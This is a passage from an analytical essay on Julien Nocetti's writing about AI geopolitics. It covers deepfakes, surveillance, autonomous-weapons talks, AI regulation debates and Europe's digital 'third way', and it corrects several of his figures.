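Neither of Nocetti's two political examples is a case of AI propaganda. In April 2018 a video of Barack Obama using insulting language drew more than three million views in a few days. The actor and director Jordan Peele, who appears in it, had made it with BuzzFeed as a public warning about deepfakes. The 2019 video in which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, seems drunk was political manipulation, but not a deepfake. Somebody had slowed down real footage so that she seemed to slur her words. Nocetti says the video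 showed how fast the technology was progressing, but it took only a crude edit.

He also wrongly writes that Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that harvested Facebook profiles before the 2016 American election, took the data of nearly 90 million American users. Facebook's estimate was up to 87 million users worldwide, about 70 million of them in the United States. The mistake matters less than the lack of evidence on whether anyone changed their mind, since neither the number of profiles taken nor the number of video views measures that.

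Nocetti says that the interests of the big American platforms align in practice with those of people who produce political disinformation. The two groups don't need to cooperate. A platform earns money by holding attention and selling targeted advertising, so it builds the tools a propagandist needs to get attention and reach particular people. He therefore warned governments against leaving the response to deepfakes to the platforms, which were already developing their own technical remedies.

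By 2022 Nocetti had become more sceptical about deepfakes. He told OpexNews that they were not yet good enough to have a credible effect on public opinion, and that the fake video of Zelensky urging Ukrainian troops to surrender was crude. But he worried about a future video in which the president of a nuclear power announced a strike on Russia. Such a video could be dangerous even if deepfakes rarely change how people vote, because it would only have to deceive a few officials for a few minutes.

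His prediction that AI would bring more actors into propaganda has held up better. A July 2026 report from a Cambridge University programme, which de Roucy-Rochegonde cites, found that the jihadist group Boko Haram now uses AI systematically, for everything from propaganda to making explosives.

### Surveillance at home

Nocetti writes that AI breaks the link between innovation and democratisation. He rejects a belief, common in the West since the early internet, that new technology weakens dictators by spreading information. Computer vision and facial recognition help a government watch people, and they work better the more data it collects. An authoritarian state can therefore innovate and tighten its control at the same time. Nocetti saw China in 2019 as the most complete example.

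Nocetti considered the spread of AI surveillance systems to liberal democracies, especially in Europe, to be new. He wasn't surprised that authoritarian governments from the Persian Gulf to South-East Asia were buying them. European governments were introducing automated border checks, software that predicts crime, facial recognition and "safe city" networks of urban cameras. These systems do work that used to require police officers, and they monitor far more people. Nocetti adds that states want citizens to control themselves because they know they are being watched, on the model of China's social credit system. He gives no evidence that European governments had this aim.

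Nocetti sees three risks for Europe from AI surveillance. The first is dependence on China, whose companies were the main suppliers of the technology. Huawei alone supplied it to more than 50 countries, and Chinese safe-city or smart-city projects had reached cities in Germany, Spain, France, Italy and Serbia. The second risk is to civil liberties, because governments were adopting intrusive systems without real public debate. The third is to Europe's credibility, because the EU had presented itself as a leader in data protection with its 2018 General Data Protection Regulation and was now sending the opposite signal.

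These risks call for different remedies. Buying cameras from a French company would reduce dependence on China but would not protect the people being filmed. Nocetti's examples are partly reassuring about civil liberties, since Londoners were protesting and San Francisco had banned its police from using facial recognition. Residents of a Chinese city can't do that, so the same camera is less dangerous where courts and voters can have it removed. The contradiction with data protection is more political than legal, because the 2018 regulation does not cover police work, which has a separate EU directive, but a foreign government that wants to justify its own cameras is unlikely to care about the difference.

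### Why the weapons talks stall

Nocetti says international rules are lacking because technology moves faster than diplomacy and the strongest military powers don't want to be bound. Civil society groups, mostly from English-speaking countries, had pushed governments into the debate, which had focused on lethal autonomous weapons.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts. The central question is when a machine can be said to decide by itself to kill. France and Germany wanted to consider only fully autonomous systems, while the Americans preferred to talk about mine clearance and help with decisions. Washington and Moscow both opposed any ban or moratorium, and in September 2018 they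 prevented supporters of a ban from getting a UN mandate to negotiate one.

The definition matters. A rule that covers only machines acting without a person wouldn't apply to Lavender, because an operator approved each target, however quickly. A ban on "killer robots" could therefore still allow the use of AI that has raised the most serious questions in recent wars.

Nocetti's account of American and Russian opposition still holds. In 2021 the United States, Japan and other countries blocked progress towards binding measures (The Japan Times, 2021). Support for a treaty still grew, and in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from an existing draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A year later, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, quoted a senior diplomat as saying that the American position had hardened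 over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, arguing that international humanitarian law already governs how armies fight, and Russia, India and Turkey agreed.

The decisive conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disagreement. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three both phrases were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal force open. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns on international law, and he is plainly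 disappointed, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the same result. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement".

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the conference that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", which is almost exactly what Nocetti had written. But the details fit Nocetti's other explanation better. Most of the governments were ready to negotiate, and they failed because the convention works by consensus. Any one state can block a decision, however quickly diplomats work. A majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold recommends, but the states building the weapons might not sign it.

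The positions countries took in Geneva also complicate Nocetti's prediction that the rules for AI would be less Western than those for the internet, whose technical standards were mostly American. The seven countries that proposed negotiations were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The United States sided with Russia and India. On this issue, a country's position seems to depend more on how much it expects to gain from the weapons than on whether it belongs to the West.

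### Companies that ask for laws

Nocetti expected AI to have several sets of rules, as the internet does, each dealing with a different problem, and that is how things have developed. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments. Both cover only civilian uses, and neither can make binding rules. The panel resembles the AI counterpart to the UN's climate panel that Emmanuel Macron proposed in 2018.

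Nocetti favoured joint rule-making, known as multi-stakeholder governance, but warned that it had to be truly pluralist, because large companies would dominate the meetings if civil society merely attended. He thought these companies had taken up the language of "ethics" mainly to avoid binding regulation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke against general regulation of AI in September 2019, a few months after the company closed its new external ethics committee.

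Some company heads now ask for binding law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the law require developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks and submit to outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. He had already complained about slow institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. His latest proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

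Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Donald Trump on AI, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator ends up serving the industry it supervises. For example, a large company may welcome expensive safety tests because smaller rivals can't afford them. Sacks had said in September that developers were responsible for the safety of their products, and that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Some on the left also worry about capture. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

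Nocetti's claim that companies talk about ethics to escape the law no longer fits all of them, but his warning about their influence fits better than before, since a company that helps write a law can shape it more than one that merely opposes it. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer, so this influence isn't a reason to reject Amodei's plan. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks prefers product liability, under which a company needs no approval beforehand but pays for the harm its products cause. Liability works well for ordinary defects but badly for disasters too large for any company to pay for, which are the kind Amodei wants the government to prevent.

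## What place does he see for Europe, and how did the French debate take up his analysis?

Nocetti thinks Europe needs both rules for AI and the capacity to build it. Over five years, he grew less confident that the rules could make up for a lack of capacity. In 2017 he wrote in Le Monde that Europe had "remained silent" even though public debates about AI were emerging. In 2019 he described a European "third way" based on ethics and data protection. In 2021 he found the EU still heavily dependent on foreign technology, and in 2022 he told a seminar at Sciences Po that the third way was hypothetical.

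### From silence to a third way

The silence Nocetti complained about was already ending. In *Un nain coincé entre deux géants ?*, Gabriel (2021) traces the EU's AI policy to a digital summit in Tallinn on 29 September 2017. In October the heads of government asked the European Commission for a common approach, and the Commission produced one the following April. All but three member states agreed to work on it together. Gabriel, a historian who wrote the paper for a research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium, thinks the 2016 Brexit vote set off the rethinking that led to this policy.

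By the time of the 2019 study, Europe had taken a third way. American companies preferred to regulate themselves and the Chinese state controlled technology from the centre, whereas Europe set legal limits that protect individuals and bind companies wherever they come from. The model was the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to any company that targets people living in the EU. A foreign company can't easily give up so large a market, so it complies, and it may find one set of rules for all its customers cheaper than two. A European law can therefore change how companies behave in countries where the EU has no authority. Gabriel credits the regulation with making California and Japan see that they needed their own data laws.

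Nocetti says that Europe and Canada campaigned for ethical AI partly because they thought it would set them apart commercially in an industry that American and Chinese companies dominated.

The EU also had more AI researchers than either the United States or China in 2017, but Nocetti considered this lead precarious because American universities and the Chinese government were competing for the best of them. Microsoft, IBM, Facebook and Huawei had all invested heavily in AI in France, so a researcher could work in a foreign company's French laboratory and add to its know-how without emigrating. Nocetti expected the brain drain to worsen relations with the technology giants, though he thought European politicians were too impressed by the industry's account of itself to risk an open crisis.

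In *La guerre de l’intelligence artificielle aura-t-elle lieu ?*, a paper from the French foreign ministry's planning staff, Guillaume and Pajot (2018) give an example of American companies benefiting from French training. Moustapha Cissé began his studies in Senegal and took a doctorate in computer science in Paris. Facebook's French laboratory hired him in 2016, and Google then recruited him to run its new AI research centre in Accra, Ghana.

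The 2019 study ends with a warning that Europe had little time left to keep its capacity to innovate and some technological autonomy.

### An expert body modelled on the climate panel

France and Canada had the most ambitious plan for turning ethics into diplomacy. When Emmanuel Macron presented France's AI strategy in March 2018, he proposed an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel, in which scientists assess published research so that governments can argue from the same facts. The two countries then announced an international expert group that would bring together scientists, companies, governments and civil society.

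In October 2019 Paris and Ottawa launched a Global Partnership on AI to deal with ethics, trust and responsibility, with centres of expertise in Paris and Montreal. It started from the Montreal Declaration of December 2018, which lists ten principles, including respect for privacy and human responsibility for decisions. Nocetti called the partnership the outline of a system of governance, since its founders hoped it would help a consensus emerge.

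The partnership did not become AI's equivalent of the climate panel. In *Rapport d'information sur les géants du numérique*, published in June 2021, National Assembly members David and Lenne (2021) still recommended, as an interesting possibility, an international council of experts modelled on that panel. They treated the partnership separately and wanted France to use its presidency to invite African states to join. In 2024 the partnership merged with the AI work of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries. A year later the UN created the scientific panel that Macron had wanted.

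### Does the talk of ethics hide a disagreement?

The 2019 study itself contains the best objection to the third way. Nocetti reports a view he had heard from European experts in London that September, that Europe's agreement about ethics is only a screen (*paravent*) hiding the member states' disagreement on industrial policy, investment and training for AI.

He answers the charge of indecision only in part, as he admits. He points out that the Commission had put 52 experts to work on ethical rules, published a first version at the end of 2018, and given responsibility for digital policy to Margrethe Vestager, who was known for her resolve and already oversaw competition. But the critics had said that governments disagreed about industry, not that the Commission was doing nothing about ethics. If they were right, one would still expect to see a set of ethical guidelines.

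Gabriel explains that the EU is an association of states that are supposed to share certain values, so values are the lowest common denominator on which it can build an AI policy, and that it has few tools besides its power to make rules. He also gives some evidence against the objection. France planned to invest 1.5 billion euros in AI and Germany 3 billion by 2025, and their national strategies resemble each other and the Commission's. Both countries want European centres of excellence and more data sharing. However, these were still two national budgets, and Britain, which according to Gabriel invested more in AI than any other European state, was leaving the EU.

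Even the agreement on values may be shallow. In March 2021 a parliamentary inquiry into digital sovereignty discussed its first findings, as recorded in Warsmann and Latombe (2021), *Bâtir et promouvoir une souveraineté numérique nationale et européenne*. The findings recommended a third way that put European values at the centre of digital strategy. Philippe Gosselin, one of the deputies, pointed out that Ireland, the Netherlands and the former Eastern bloc countries see those values differently in detail, and that these differences reflect different ideas about economics and power. The rapporteur, Philippe Latombe, conceded that states agree on the principle but diverge when they apply it.

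### A digital colony?

Two years later, Nocetti (2021) returned to the subject in *L’Europe reste-t-elle une « colonie numérique » des États-Unis ?*. He takes the phrase "digital colony" from a French Senate report of March 2013, published three months before Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. European leaders had talked about digital sovereignty ever since, but Nocetti complains that they usually define it by listing what they lack. Ten years earlier the question was who controlled the internet, and by 2021 it also covered AI, cloud computing, quantum computers and chips. Europe had almost entirely lost its autonomy in chips and had only a few large producers, such as Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics.

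The dispute over 5G is his clearest case. Europe had been Huawei's largest market outside China since 2013. Huawei offered networks that were ready to install but carried possible security risks, while American diplomats threatened Britain, Germany and France with consequences if they accepted. European companies made the same equipment, but the member states still could not agree on a policy, and each chose its own. That makes the dispute better evidence for the *paravent* objection than anything in the 2019 study.

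Twenty-two French and German companies had backed Gaia-X, a European cloud project, since 2019. They wanted common standards that would let data move between national data centres, rather than a rival to Amazon. But European cloud companies already relied on Amazon's and Microsoft's standards, so their systems could work together only by following those. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Palantir, Huawei and Alibaba could also take part in the discussions. A rule-maker without its own industry may therefore end up formalising standards set by others.

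Nocetti's budget comparison is unreliable. He says Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, is worth 13.6 billion euros a year, almost the same as the 13.3 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spends on research and development. But he gives the programme's total as 81.4 billion euros for the seven years from 2021 to 2027, or 11.6 billion a year. He seems to have divided by six instead of seven. He gives no year or source for the Alphabet figure. He also puts the smaller Digital Europe programme at 800 million euros a year, though his total of 6.8 billion works out to about 970 million.

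The comparison is also rather loose, because it leaves out what national governments and European companies spend on research and so makes Europe look poorer than it is. But Horizon Europe funds every field of innovative technology, so only part of its money goes to digital projects, and it divides that money among many competing teams. Nocetti worries that many of their results will never leave the laboratory. He is right about the imbalance, since a single company's research budget is of the same order as an EU-wide programme's.

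He does credit Europe with some assets. The value of its technology companies had quadrupled in five years, it had the largest number of top AI scientists, and it had more software developers than the United States. He takes these points from a speech by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who had good reason to be encouraging. The rise in the companies' value is also weak evidence of Europe's position unless one knows how fast American and Chinese companies grew over the same period.

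Nocetti wants Europe to be able to choose what and whom it depends on. He rejects both the view that Europe is a vassal and the hope that it can do without foreign suppliers. Being able to choose is a more useful aim than independence, because a government can decide to tolerate foreign office software but not a foreign monopoly on the chips in its telephone network.

### Referees don't win

He went further in April 2022, at a seminar held by two Sciences Po research centres. The minutes, Cevipof-OFCE's *La décolonisation numérique de l'Europe* (2022), record him as doubting that values were enough to make Europe a digital power. He said the EU, as a rule-maker, was a little like a referee, and that referees don't win in international relations. He advised Europeans to rank their dependencies and deal with the most critical first, as the Nordic and Baltic states were inclined to do. He thought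 the French were too obsessed with the American tech giants.

He still thought people underestimated the problem of talent. Europe had to train its own experts, keep them, and attract others from abroad. Start-ups depended heavily on American or Israeli venture capital, which made it hard for them to grow and stay European. He also said that Europe must accept "losing time", although in 2019 he had warned that time was running out. The minutes include no explanation, but the two remarks are compatible if he meant that Europe should build capacity quickly without rushing to buy whatever is available.

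Pierre Noro, another speaker, defended the third way. He agreed that values were not enough but thought them necessary, because a Europe that copies American products will always be behind. His example was the database of French medical records, which the state chose Microsoft to host without a call for tenders, and so without first working out what it needed. Noro wanted Europe to look for shortcuts, such as browsers and applications that protect privacy or use little energy, and to support them through public purchasing. This answers part of Nocetti's objection, since a rule can create demand for a product that European companies are well placed to make, though they still need the money and engineers to make it.

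### What the AI Act changed

The EU has since turned the third way into binding law. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses such as selecting job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Like the data protection regulation, the act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe.

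The Act weakens one version of the *paravent* objection, because governments that agreed only on empty rhetoric would not have passed a law with heavy fines. It only partly addresses Nocetti's complaint that the Commission's 2021 draft was vague about facial recognition, which he thought weakened the EU's moral position. The final law bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

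In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk AI, most of which were due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready. The Commission also wanted to lighten the burden on European business, which suggests it had come to share some of Nocetti's doubts about regulating AI without a European industry to match.

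In June 2026 the European Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty, the side of the problem that the critics in London said Europe was avoiding. The proposal doesn't settle their objection, because they described a disagreement among the member states, which have to negotiate the laws and find much of the money.

### Similar views, reached separately

Other French analysts had reached much the same position before Nocetti's 2019 study, so agreement with him is not in itself a sign of his influence. Like him, Guillaume and Pajot criticise the hype about AI and argue that acquiring a technology is not the same as mastering it. Their paper came out in July 2018, and neither it nor his study cites the other. They worked for the planning staff that Nocetti has since joined.

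They were more hopeful about Europe. They thought it had lost the contest over resources but might still win the one over models, meaning ways of organising AI and the values behind them. Private investment in AI in 2016 was only 2 billion dollars in Europe, compared with 10 billion in Asia and 18 billion in the United States. They advised Europe to support its own companies and keep its researchers rather than imitate the American and Chinese giants. It should also look for allies among people elsewhere who were uneasy about unregulated technology, including the giants' former employees.

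The two analyses differ most over the quarrel between Silicon Valley and Washington. Guillaume and Pajot thought that Donald Trump's election and the revolt at Google over Project Maven might separate the American companies from their government, and that Europe could then offer them a partnership in exchange for better behaviour. Nocetti feared that a similar split would help hostile powers. Guillaume and Pajot's view was more original, but events have not confirmed either view.

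Nicolas Miailhe's article of the same year in *Politique étrangère* is bleaker. He calls the American and Chinese powers "digital empires" and describes Europe as lagging behind and trying to react with new regulations. He considers Africa one of the main places these empires compete for. Nocetti says little about Africa and mentions "digital colonialism" once, in his conclusion.

Pajot returned to the question in 2024, also in *Politique étrangère*. He accepted that the United States and China form a duopoly but denied that Europe was out of the race. This is close to what Nocetti had argued in 2021, and it also develops naturally from Pajot's own 2018 paper.

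### Who used the study

The evidence that French legislators consulted him is firmer. David and Lenne's chronological list of witnesses begins with Nocetti. The Assembly's foreign affairs committee had set up their inquiry on 20 November 2019, the month his study came out. The second part of their report presents Europe as a third way for digital technology. They argue that Europe should become a creative force as well as a regulator, without trying at all costs to build a European Google. Warsmann and Latombe heard him on 11 March 2021, five days before the meeting at which the deputies discussed the third way.

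Deputies thought Nocetti worth hearing early, and the timing suggests he may have influenced them, but the witness lists don't establish that he changed anyone's mind. The second inquiry held 83 hearings lasting 104 hours in total, and its witnesses included Google, Amazon, Huawei and Charles Thibout, who thinks the AI race rests on a fantasy. The Commission and Macron's government were also already using similar language.

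Thibout may also have influenced Nocetti. In the 2021 article, Nocetti writes that Europe's third way "peine à se dessiner" (is struggling to take shape) in the face of the United States and China. Three months earlier, in June, Thibout had published an article in Le Monde under a headline with almost the same meaning and wording.

The direct citations of Nocetti that are easiest to find come from Louvain. In *L'intelligence artificielle, enjeu de puissance du XXIe siècle*, an analysis he wrote as a student intern, Gabriel (2020) repeats Nocetti's remark that AI is still an "unidentified object" for specialists in international relations. Like Nocetti, he says this is because the subject demands technical knowledge, changes quickly and depends on private companies. He also cites Nocetti's study when discussing China's "Sputnik moment" and the campaign against autonomous weapons. Gabriel's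 2021 paper cites it on the European Commission's group of experts and on Europe's lead in the number of researchers.

Gabriel draws on Nocetti's facts but is less cautious. He writes that states that lose the competition over AI will inevitably fall under the winners' influence, which is the kind of determinism Nocetti had warned against. The two are closer on Europe. About seven months before Nocetti's remark about referees, Gabriel concluded that debating ethics is essential if the EU is to find a place in AI but cannot be enough. These readers treat the 2019 study as a reliable introduction to the subject and do not set out to refute it, so its weaker figures and its unanswered question about industrial policy went largely unchallenged.
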